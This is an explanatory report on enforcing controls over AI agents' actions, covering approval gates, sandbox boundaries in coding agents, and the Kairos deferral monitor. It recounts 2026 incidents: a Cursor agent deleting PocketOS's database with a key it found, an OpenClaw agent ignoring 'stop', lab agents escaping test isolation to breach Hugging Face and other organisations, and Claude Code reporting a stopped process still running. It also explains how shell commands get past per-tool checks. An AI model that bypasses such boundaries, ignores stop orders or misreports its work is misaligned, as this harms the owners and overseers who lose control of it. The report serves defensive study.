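The main tests used no language model. Each was a small program in which a tool wrote a log entry instead of sending the email or taking the payment. Khan then checked whether the entry came before or after the person's decision, and how many times it appeared.

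Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action, and all five failed when two actions ran in parallel. The approval function paused only its own branch, and the action on the other branch went ahead. CrewAI collects human feedback only after the tool has run, so it had no prior approval step to test.

Suppose the refund agent proposes two actions in one step, the $240 refund and an email telling the customer the money is on its way. The refund waits for a clerk's approval, but the email goes out at once. If the clerk then rejects the refund, the shop will already have promised it.

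Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 effects that ran in parallel with the approval step happened during the pause for approval. None of the 363 effects placed after the approval step did, nor did any of the 331 that LangGraph had scheduled for a later step. A programmer who wants an action to wait for approval therefore has to place it after the approval step.

In each of the six frameworks, Khan found at least one kind of tool that took effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled. Both versions of LangGraph repeated an effect when a run resumed, while the LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks kept a record of finished work and did not repeat it. OpenAI's SDK also does not allow a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt, so the programmer at least learns of the problem in advance.

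To see whether real models trigger the failure, Khan connected four of them to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that tend to produce parallel actions. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. Khan designed the workflow with the approval step on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the result shows how often a model's plan triggers the failure in that layout, not how often approval gates fail in companies.

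The results were milder on ordinary customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the τ²-Bench tests. GPT-4o and Claude usually gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches of calls that included a consequential action also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o combined two or more consequential actions in 9 of its 52 batches, and Claude never did.

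Whether a model issues actions together depends on the task as well as the model. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as publishing software and announcing it, the model issued both together in all 500 runs. A refund followed by an email is the same kind of job.

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small program that runs outside the framework. Each tool requests permission from it immediately before acting. SoundGate holds an action until a person decides, records rejections, releases each identified action only once and blocks anything from a cancelled run. A tool that can't reach SoundGate does not act.

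With SoundGate in place, no effect happened during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. In 20 τ-bench conversations, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes, adding about a millisecond to each. Khan designed both the repair and the tests, though the tests are simple enough for someone else to repeat. The result covers only tools that require SoundGate's approval before acting, so a tool that a programmer forgot to connect still acts without permission.

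### Which boundaries held in three coding agents

Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, such as separate memory for each process, resource limits and audit logs, and looked for a counterpart to each in today's agents. They found none for 65, and only 11 worked in essentially the same way as in an operating system. Another 26 had a counterpart whose protection depended on the model following instructions or on a check that covered only some routes. The remaining 14 worked differently enough that the usual security reasoning no longer applied.

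Not all of the 116 are protections, so not all of the 65 are security holes. 84 of the verdicts rest only on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design. A "missing" verdict means the researchers found no counterpart, but a product's maker may know of one.

Li and colleagues also tested 25 mechanisms in 13 experiments on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. All three used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, in isolated containers with no internet connection. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued fixed tool calls, which showed what the harness would block regardless of the model's behavior. In others, the model selected the actions, with five runs for each setting.

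| Boundary | Where it held | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Files outside the project folder | Gemini CLI's file tool, even in the most permissive mode | Shell commands in all three agents, in the most permissive mode |
| Servers on an internal network | The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI | Shell commands in all three |
| The agent's own settings file | In no agent, in the most permissive mode | All three in that mode; Gemini CLI also in a stricter one |
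| Stopping a background task | Codex CLI | Claude Code reported success while the process ran on; Gemini CLI has no stop tool |
| Permissions of a sub-agent | No sub-agent exceeded its parent's file permissions in 45 runs | No sub-agent had narrower ones |
| Resuming a saved session | The permission mode did not carry over | No agent checked that the saved records were genuine |

The experiments confirmed 16 of the 25 verdicts and made 7 more precise. The other two changed from "missing" to "present but weak".

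In most of these cases, the check applies to only one tool, and the process as a whole has no equivalent limit. A file could therefore still change after Gemini CLI's file tool refused the change. With a real model in control, the forbidden file existed at the end of all five runs.

However, the most permissive mode is the user's choice. In other modes, Codex CLI confines the agent with a sandbox that the operating system enforces, and Claude Code asks the user for approval. The samples are also small, so even five failures in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate of 57%.

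Claude Code and Codex CLI can also have a language model review actions before they run. Li and colleagues replaced the reviewer's answers with errors, empty replies or no reply at all, and the agents blocked the action in all ten tests. They did not test whether the reviewer would approve a harmful action, and they warn that the reviewer reads text written by the agent it is judging.

In one experiment, most of the tools had no check to stop them from overwriting a change that someone else had just made to the same file. Only Claude Code's file-writing tool blocked such overwrites. The model still preserved the other person's change in all 99 valid runs, usually because it read the file again before writing. Another model or prompt might not produce this useful behaviour.

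### A claim of complete coverage, and its withdrawal

The strongest way to cover every route is to put the check in the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to the machine. Son (2026), an independent researcher, wrote an experimental operating system that does this, described in *Governed MCP*. Its kernel checks every call made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to discover and call tools. If the model that helps judge the calls is unavailable, the kernel denies them all.

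In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Son claimed that the kernel checked all 123 paths from an agent to the system. Son had no stored test results for that claim and withdrew it in a July revision. A new test program listed 59 paths and found that the kernel checked 43 of them: 15 functions available to sandboxed programs, all 20 registered tools and 8 system calls.

Ten of the other 16 paths need no check because they only read descriptive information or touch no protected resource. The remaining six are system calls that reach a resource without a check, and Son plans to cover them in a later version. The kernel therefore covered 43 of the 49 paths that needed a check, or 88%.

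Coverage was complete for tools and for sandboxed programs but incomplete for programs that make system calls directly. A company that tested only the tools would have found no gap. The new count still depends on Son's list, so it misses failures on any path that isn't listed. It is also valid only if the sandbox software and the kernel have no exploitable faults.

Enforcement that covers a path can still produce a wrong decision on it. In Son's own test of 101 tool calls, the full system let through 7 of the 37 dangerous ones.

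### Closing the other routes

The shop can use the operating system to make the gateway the only way out. Khan tested several such limits on Linux. They cover different routes, so a company may need more than one.

| Limit | Network connections | Files that other programs use | Local connections and shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoundGate's check inside each tool | Only from tools that include it | Only from tools that include it | Only from tools that include it |
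| Private network with no way out except the gate | Blocks all others | No effect | No effect |
| Allowlist in the kernel that names only the gate | Blocks all other addresses | No effect | No effect |
| Filter on system calls | Needs one of the network limits as well | Blocks all writing | Blocks both |
| Kernel rules for particular folders | No effect | Allows writing only in the permitted folder | No effect |

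Khan ran five of the repaired frameworks inside the private network. The approved actions went through SoundGate, and the kernel refused a connection from a tool that did not use SoundGate. In a separate test, a program without the system-call filter could send data out through a file, a local connection and shared memory. With the filter, all three methods failed.

These limits also reveal when a programmer has forgotten to connect a tool to the gate, because the tool produces an error the first time it tries to reach the outside. Without the limits, the tool would work and nobody would notice that it had skipped the check.

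For the shop, the agent's machine should have access to the gateway, and only the gateway should have access to the payment company. If the allowlist names the payment company directly, a script with the key can pay a refund without going through the gateway. A sandbox surrounds the whole agent, so it doesn't separate the main task from a sub-agent or an installed extension. Li and colleagues found that most existing defences work at this outer boundary and leave the agent's interior unprotected.

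A check at the payment system would cover the overnight folder too. Many payment services accept a unique token with each request and treat a second request with the same token as a repeat. This would stop a resumed LangGraph run from paying twice if the run sends the same token again. If the harness creates a new token each time, the payment system processes the requests as two separate refunds.

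Forrester describes a related method in which business-process software ties each payment to an invoice number and accepts only one payment per invoice, however many agents are involved. If the shop allowed only one refund per damaged item, it would block the later instalments of the split coat refund, but not five false claims about five different items.

### Holding effects until there is more evidence

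An ordinary gateway allows or blocks an action when the agent proposes it, but at that point a legitimate step and the start of an attack can look the same. Kairos (Hempel et al., October 2026) postpones doubtful decisions until just before the effect would become irreversible. The agent runs unmodified in a small virtual machine, and a monitor outside the virtual machine receives every file change and network request. Tools and scripts produce the same kind of event at this boundary, so the monitor covers both.

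For a proposed effect *e* and the record σ of everything the monitor has seen so far, the decision δ is:

δ(σ, e) = refuse, if a rule forbids *e*

δ(σ, e) = release, if the policy vouches for *e*

δ(σ, e) = defer, in all other cases

The policy approves an effect only if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a web address, come from a trusted source and the recipient is cleared to receive the data. For example, the agent can immediately send public data to an address named in the user's request, but Kairos defers sending it if the address came from an email.

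The agent keeps working while Kairos holds an effect. File changes go into a separate copy that only the agent can see. If a request would only return a confirmation, Kairos holds it at the boundary and gives the agent a stand-in reply. Later a person or a second language model reviews the record, including what the agent did next, and releases or discards the held effects. The reviewer cannot release anything that a rule forbids.

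Hempel and colleagues give the example of an online guide that leads a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would interfere with ordinary work. Kairos holds the script and lets the agent continue. When the script runs, it tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks that request, and the reviewer then discards the script.

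On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without Kairos. Hempel and colleagues also tested a version that refused everything the normal version would have deferred. It stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Deferral and review therefore preserved much legitimate work without measurably weakening security. An attacker who kept rewriting the planted text succeeded more often, in 8.8% of cases on a related benchmark.

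Completion rates fell more for long, open-ended tasks. On AgentDyn, the share of tasks completed during attacks fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success rate, but those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Later steps often depend on an earlier effect that has not happened yet.

The benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, so Hempel and colleagues passed the tool calls to Kairos through an adapter. The scores therefore measure the policy and the reviewer, but not the virtual machine's boundary. The researchers measured the delay from the boundary separately and found that it added about two milliseconds to each file operation or request.

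### Effects that cannot be held or undone

Holding works for a refund, because the agent can usually continue without the payment company's answer, but not for a request whose answer the agent needs immediately, such as fetching a web page. Kairos has to decide whether to allow that kind of request before sending it, because the request may carry private data to the recipient. Kairos doesn't hold the agent's written reply to its user, so it doesn't protect against false advice.

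A monitor can't take back an email or a payment after releasing it. The shop can ask the customer to return $240, but that is a second action and the customer may refuse. Some payments take two steps, an authorisation that reserves the money and a capture that collects it. If a clerk approves the authorisation and rejects the capture, the money stays reserved until someone cancels the reservation. Khan suggests requiring approval at whichever step is irrevocable.

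By the time a held refund is discarded, the agent may already have read the stand-in reply and be treating the payment as successful. Kairos can't remove the reply from the model's context, so it sends the agent a notice that the refund did not happen. The agent still has to take the notice into account when it writes to the customer.

A hold can also last too long. If no clerk responds, SoundGate keeps the refund waiting indefinitely, which is safe for the shop but bad for a customer who is owed the money. Khan tested a timer that rejects a held action after a deadline. Approving the action later has no effect, and the agent must submit a new request.

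### Permitted actions and the plan behind them

Forrester argues that controls at this boundary govern the systems around an agent but not its reasoning. The problem is worse when a company buys the agent from someone else, because the buyer doesn't control the agent's prompts or testing and may not be able to see its plans.

Hempel and colleagues argue, in the case of Kairos, that a denied action does no damage, whatever plan produced it. Kairos's boundary works the same way whether a harmful effect comes from planted text, a badly trained model, a compromised tool or a simple mistake. Forrester concedes that blocking is effective when the damage requires a particular interaction that the company can deny. The argument seems especially strong for an agent bought from a vendor, since the buyer can restrict its network access and credentials without knowing how it reasons.

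The reply fails when the company permits every step. Forrester proposes five tests of this kind, and three concern totals. In one, an agent splits a $5,000 payment into five transfers to stay within a $1,000 limit. In another, an agent makes 200 permitted lookups and assembles a customer database that no single user may export. In the third, five agents each contact the same customer on one day, although company policy allows only one contact. A rule on a shared total would catch all three, as it would the five $90 refunds. Forrester calls the five cases unsolved, but its invoice-number method stops the split payment without examining the agent's plan.

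In the other two tests, the agent takes no forbidden action for the gateway to block. In the first, an agent asks a manager to approve a supplier. It mentions the low price, fast delivery and existing relationship, but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager approves, and the gateway correctly releases the order. In the second, a user asks for the cheapest cloud provider that meets the company's requirements. The agent gradually gives more weight to speed and recommends one that costs 40% more.

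Some vendors try to control the agent's plan. One method gives all planning to a separate system, which Forrester says turns the agent into "a glorified function call". Another checks the plan before the agent starts, which works only as long as the agent follows the plan.

The shop can protect its approvals more easily by having the clerk's screen load the customer's refund history directly from the payment system, so the clerk sees earlier claims even if the agent leaves them out. The cloud recommendation is harder to catch because the agent only wrote text, so someone has to compare the prices.

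## Incidents in which agents acted against their instructions

Two weaknesses found in the tests also appeared in real accidents in 2026. An agent could get around a check, and it could keep going after being told to stop. In April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. In February, an email agent kept clearing out its owner's inbox while she was telling it to stop. Both owners had given written instructions not to do these things, and both published their accounts within days.

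### PocketOS: one request with a stored key

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account comes from its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026 he had an agent working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By his account, it went like this:

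1. The agent ran into a mismatch between credentials.
2. It looked for another key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that key to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the key in a single web request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, asking it to delete a volume (a storage disk).
4. The volume held the production data, and Railway deleted it at once. The deletion took nine seconds.

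On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the deleted data were back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also reports that the customer has all its data again.

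Crane wrote that the agent had destroyed the backups along with the database, because Railway stored both in the same volume. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, but that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Railway offers daily, weekly and monthly backups, which it keeps for 6, 27 and 89 days. Backing up on more of these schedules wouldn't have helped Crane that weekend, because one request had put all of the volume's backups out of his reach.

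### What the confession is worth

Crane and Railway both published the same request, and both say that the key came from a file on the user's machine and that the deletion ran immediately. Railway could see the request and the key from its own side, but not the credential mismatch or the agent's search through the files, so Crane is the only source for those details. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

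Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against guessing, and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents the reply as a confession and as evidence of what went wrong.

The model's reply is weak evidence of why it ran the command, because it generated the reply afterwards, from a conversation that already contained the command and the owner's question. The reply may accurately list what happened, and a reader can check the commands against the log. But a language model would write a plausible reason for the command at that point whether or not anything like that reason influenced it. Any reasoning that Cursor saved from before the deletion would be better evidence, though still not proof.

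In its reply, the agent quoted a rule against destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the request to Railway did not involve it. Most people would take the rule to cover deleting a database as well, but code that enforced it literally would have let the request through.

### Which control would have saved the database

| Control point | On 24 April | What it did or could have done |
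|---|---|---|
| System prompt and project rules | Present, by Crane's account | Did not prevent the request |
| Harness permission check | Cursor's documentation described guardrails against destructive commands; Crane does not explain why they failed to act | Asking a person before the request would have stopped it |
| Policy gateway | Neither account mentions one | Would have stopped it only if the agent had no other route to Railway |
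| Credential | A long-lived key to the whole account, in a file | A key without access to production should have failed |
| Sandbox and network limits | The agent could read the file and reach Railway | Blocking either would have stopped it |
| Railway's programming interface | Deleted the volume without confirmation or delay | A delay would have let Crane undo the deletion |

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's keys can be restricted. Crane complains that they cannot, and that every key is effectively a master key. Abdelwahab says that Railway has keys for an account, a workspace or a single project, and that a project key can be limited to one environment. He concedes that the screen for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a key with more access than the work required.

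Both can be partly right. Those three kinds of key limit where the holder can act, but Crane wanted a limit on what the holder can do, so that a key for changing domains could never delete a disk. If he had needed to change domains in production, a key limited to production might still have allowed the deletion. Railway does offer finer permissions for outside applications that act for a user, but Crane had made an ordinary key for Railway's command-line tool. Customers also asked for keys with narrower scope in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum.

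The missing delay is the clearer failure, because Railway had already built one into its dashboard, where users had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. Deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, had used that interface to delete the wrong one of two volumes and lost production data. A Railway employee replied that the interface bypassed the safeguard.

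That customer describes the deletion as their own mistake and mentions no agent. A control at the destination would have protected both companies, whoever sent the request. Railway added the 48-hour delay to the interface after the PocketOS incident, which Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives as the reason.

Some of Railway's other remedies would have done less. Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which issues short-lived keys for chosen projects and offers a fixed set of tools. The agent at PocketOS would have bypassed that server, because it used a stored key and an ordinary web request, although Abdelwahab writes that the server's limits mean an agent cannot "go rogue" there. An evaluation can't intercept a request to delete a disk either, though Crane quotes the chief executive's first reaction, that this shouldn't be possible because "We have evals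 for this."

### OpenClaw: an instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. The agent ran on a Mac mini at her home, and she messaged it from her phone. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in a second inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

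The agent began deleting anyway. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes the screenshots.

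The size of the loss is uncertain. TechBriefly (2026) reports that more than 200 emails were deleted. In a later message, the agent said it had "trashed and archived" hundreds of emails, which is less severe than permanent deletion because mail services usually let people restore messages from the trash for a while.

Yue blamed *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long session fills that space, the harness replaces the older text with a shorter version. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger this and that her instruction was lost in the process. She had used the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, but that inbox may never have filled the space, so she probably learned very little about this failure from it.

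Her explanation is plausible, but no one has published the compacted text, which would settle it. The agent's later statement seems to contradict her account but doesn't refute it. According to Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just put the instruction back in the model's context, so it would probably have answered in much the same way whether or not the instruction had survived compaction.

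Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her on another possible cause, saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one.

### Why "stop" did not stop it

A lost instruction can't explain why the agent ignored three new ones. The more likely cause is how the harness handled them. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" was hard-coded into OpenClaw. A hard-coded command takes effect regardless of what the model outputs. Yue's messages all contained extra words or different ones, so the harness may have treated them as ordinary conversation.

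The release notes for the next version support this. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and an exact "do not do that" to the list of recognised phrases, two of the three that Yue had typed. A phrase still had to stand alone, and the third, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the examples in the notes. The notes don't mention Yue, but the version number includes the date 24 February, a day after her post.

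A longer list would help only a little, because the owner still has to notice the problem and type something on the list, and by then the agent has already done some damage. The owner can have very little time to react. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

OpenClaw could also require a person's approval before running commands on the host machine, as its *Exec approvals* documentation describes. In a May 2026 copy of that documentation, the default is to run commands without asking for approval. Yue's settings aren't public, but the screenshots show one command after another with no approval in between.

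The agent used the same mail program to search the inbox and to empty it. Even with the approval gate on, the deletions might have gone through if Yue had set the gate to always allow that program so that she didn't have to approve every search.

The simplest control would have been a read-only credential for her mail, since she had asked the agent only for suggestions. The mail service would then have rejected every deletion, regardless of how much of her instruction the agent retained. She would have had to delete the messages herself or grant wider access after seeing the list, which seems a small inconvenience for a first run on a real inbox.

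The agent offered a different remedy, telling Yue that it had written her rule into its memory file. Tom's Hardware notes that the file's contents effectively survive compaction, so the entry would help if compaction was the cause. But the entry is still only an instruction, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the database despite having rules that it could quote afterwards.

### When the laboratories' own agents got out

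Most of the laboratories' incidents in 2026 happened during tests and training, usually with no boundary between the exercise and the outside world.

From 11 to 13 July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, although they were supposed to be isolated. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

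Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

Anthropic had a similar problem for longer. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. The earliest tests were in April, at least three months before the disclosure. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

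It is less clear that these agents disobeyed. If an agent is told to attack a practice target and can also reach a real one, its instructions may give it no way to tell them apart. A network limit that allows access only to the practice machines doesn't depend on the agent noticing the difference.

OpenAI caught one case sooner. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and reported the incident within five days. It then suspended all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the suspension to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites. In both accounts the suspension targeted work with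 tools, so it was an action control applied to a whole company.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also used the bluntest model control, which is to withhold the model. It shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

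Shelving the release prevents harm through outside customers' use better than any gateway can, because an unreleased model can't do harm through a forgotten key or an unprotected interface. But customers also lose all the useful work the model might have done. Shelving the release doesn't restrict use inside OpenAI, where the Hugging Face attack began. Preventing harm there requires suspending tool use or isolating the model effectively.

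The decision also affects how to interpret the encouraging result from OpenAI's scope test, in which GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target. Together, the two findings suggest that a company shouldn't assume good behaviour will carry over from one version to the next. They don't prove that GPT-6.1 Astra is worse, because its tests may have been harder.

### Why these reports don't add up to a rate

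Two public databases collect cases like these, and their accounts differ. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery, and its AI-generated summary reports significant data loss. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* adds that Railway helped recover the data. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says that Yue's agent only tried to delete her emails. Anyone counting agents that destroyed data would get different totals from different entries.

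The AI Incident Database's numbering can't be used to measure growth in these incidents either. The numbers evidently don't follow the order of events, since Yue's case from February has a higher number than PocketOS's from April, and they cover AI incidents of every kind.

We can't calculate how often agents act against their instructions, because nobody publishes the number of tasks they finish without trouble. The number of incidents is just as uncertain, because some reports get far more attention than others. Yue's post spread partly because of her job, and Crane asked reporters to contact him. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer called johanstivenrengifo reported that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a disk holding some 400 megabytes of production backups. That thread has no replies and would be easy to miss, and it may describe either a real loss or a misunderstanding.

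Some reported incidents never happened. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (May 2026) wrote that Railway's built-in agent had erased a database and then suggested restoring a backup. Railway's automated reply pointed out that both changes in the screenshots were labeled "Discarded". Railway holds such changes for the user to review before applying them, and it had never applied these. The agent had apparently described a deletion that the review step prevented.

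That near miss became public only because the customer believed the agent. When a control works and everyone understands what it did, usually no one reports it. Case reports therefore overrepresent systems whose controls failed, and they can't show how many deletions a 48-hour delay or a read-only credential has prevented. A company could learn more from its own records of blocked and reversed calls if someone checks which of them would have done harm.

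The cause is often uncertain as well. Crane mentions an earlier case in which a Cursor agent deleted files and ended processes despite an order to halt. A Cursor employee attributed it to a bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent, so the software failed as well as the model. Waqas reported in *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* (November 2026) that a Railway engineer had admitted testing agents on a competitor, Primcloud. Primcloud's founder says that the agents looked for customers' secrets and scanned its network, though no data were lost. If the engineer asked for that, the agents followed their instructions, and the case should be counted separately.

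## Surveys and usage records of how organisations govern agents

Surveys can cover companies whose controls work, which incident reports miss. In survey results from early 2026, 21% of companies had mature governance for autonomous agents, 75% of business leaders put security, compliance and auditability first when deploying agents, and the average enterprise ran about 37 agents, more than half of them without security oversight or logging. None of these results shows how many companies can stop an agent's action.

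The 21% comes from Deloitte and the 75% from KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026). In TechRadar's *How to move from AI discovery to AI enforcement*, an executive at the security vendor Morphisec credits the third result to Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* (February 2026), but that report doesn't contain it. The result probably comes from Gravitee (2026), a company that sells software for managing agents.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Figure on controls |
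|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries, all at organisations that already use AI daily | August–September 2025 | 21% report a mature model for governing autonomous agents |
| KPMG | Executives at US organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 75% call security, compliance and auditability the most critical requirements |
| Microsoft | 1,725 data security leaders in several countries | July–August 2025 | 47% are implementing specific security controls for generative AI |
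| Gravitee | 750 senior technology staff in the US and UK | December 2025 | 47% of agents are not actively monitored and secured (53% in press reports) |

### What the percentages measure

Deloitte does not define "mature" where it reports the 21% figure for mature governance, and it does not print the survey question behind that figure, although it does print the questions behind its charts. One leader might have meant a committee and a written policy, and another a gateway that holds payments. Only 23% of the companies used agents at least moderately, so many of those without a mature model probably had few agents to govern. The two percentages don't show whether the companies that used agents more were the ones with mature governance.

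In TechRadar's *A live operational risk*, an executive at the security company Exabeam writes that the companies in the 21% give every production agent a defined boundary, and that "something fires" when an agent crosses it. Deloitte recommends boundaries, real-time monitoring and audit trails when it presents the figure, but does not report that the 21% have them.

KPMG's 75% figure measures a priority, which a company can hold without having any controls. In the same survey, 60% of organisations restrict agents from accessing sensitive data without human oversight, and nearly half use human-in-the-loop controls in high-risk workflows. These results are closer to measuring controls, and either control could stop an action if software enforces it. KPMG doesn't say in its announcement whether software enforces them or staff just have instructions. The announcement also gives the sample as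 130 leaders, but its data tables add up to 305.

In the next quarter's survey, 63% of leaders told KPMG that they required human validation of agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier. But this validation may come too late to stop an agent's action. For example, a clerk could check the refund agent's reply to the customer after the agent has already sent the money.

The meaning of "agent" also changes. KPMG's figure for companies that had deployed agents was 11% in the first quarter of 2025, 42% in the third and 26% in the fourth. KPMG says leading companies were not pulling back, and that leaders had adopted a stricter definition of a true agent. By June 2026 the figure was above 50%, according to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). If some respondents changed their definition between surveys, part of any trend in "governed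 agents" comes from that change.

### Where the 37 agents came from

*Cyber Pulse* includes a usage record. Microsoft counted agents that customers had built with two of its tools and that were active during the last 28 days of November 2025. More than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had at least one. An agent counted as active if it had a single conversation with a user or a single autonomous run, so the record shows that agents are widespread but gives little indication of how much work they do. The record doesn't cover controls. The 47% in the table comes from a separate online survey about generative AI in general, including chatbots.

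Gravitee's survey matches the misattributed figures much better. The polling firm Opinion Matters questioned 500 people in the US and 250 in the UK at organisations with more than 250 employees, according to IT Brief UK. A CSO Online article, which longform.social reposted, gives a mean of 36.9 agents per business, with a mean of 53% not actively monitored and secured. Gravitee's own announcement puts that share at 47%. The two percentages add up to 100, so someone may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares.

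Gravitee's headline of 3 million agents is an extrapolation. It takes government estimates of 77,000 large businesses in the US and 8,250 in the UK and assumes the survey's mean for each:

85,250 × 36.9 ≈ 3.15 million

A few companies with thousands of agents can pull up the mean, so 37 may be far from typical. "Monitored and secured" also joins two different things. If a company logs every call its refund agent makes but can't block any of them, its technology chief could reasonably answer either way. The survey's 88% for security or privacy incidents similarly combines companies that experienced an incident with companies that only suspected one.

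By June, Gravitee was reporting 7.2 million agents, of which 2.4 million were "fully autonomous", meaning they could decide and act without approval. *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) describes those agents as operating without human oversight, but the definition doesn't imply that. An agent that pays $15 refunds without approval would count as fully autonomous, even if a gateway would stop it from paying $240.

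### Who pays for the surveys and who answers them

All four organisations in the table sell advice or software for governing AI, and alarming results help them sell it. Vendors paid for two recent surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association that looks more independent, and helped write the questions. The agent-security company Zenity commissioned *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which drew on 445 responses from September and November 2025. Token Security paid for *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), which had 418 responses from January 2026.

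In the first of these, 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. The percentage doesn't show whether an agent got past a technical limit or nobody had set one, as with the stored key at PocketOS. These two problems have different remedies.

Respondents also have a motive to overstate their oversight, since few executives want to report that they have lost track of their software. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, another vendor survey, found that 90% of executives were confident they could see which AI tools their organisation used, while 52% of employees admitted using AI tools without approval. The two groups may not work for the same companies, and not all AI tools are agents. Still, a manager who doesn't know about an agent can't include it when estimating how many agents the company monitors. If 82% of companies do have unknown agents, most answers to Gravitee's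 question are based on an incomplete count.

The vendor's interest and the respondent's interest bias the figures in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think these biases cancel out. The surveys are decent evidence that many companies deployed agents before deciding how to control them. I wouldn't use any of them to quantify enforcement.

### Logging an action and being able to stop it

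An article for ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, argues that most enterprise AI deployments can log what happened but cannot interrupt what is about to happen. This is the author's judgement, without data, but the article gives a plausible reason for it. Many companies already own software that scores risk or classifies data, but they have not connected it to a control that can stop the workflow while it is running.

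In the refund agent example, such a company would have an accurate record that the $240 payment was high-risk, but the customer would still have received the money.

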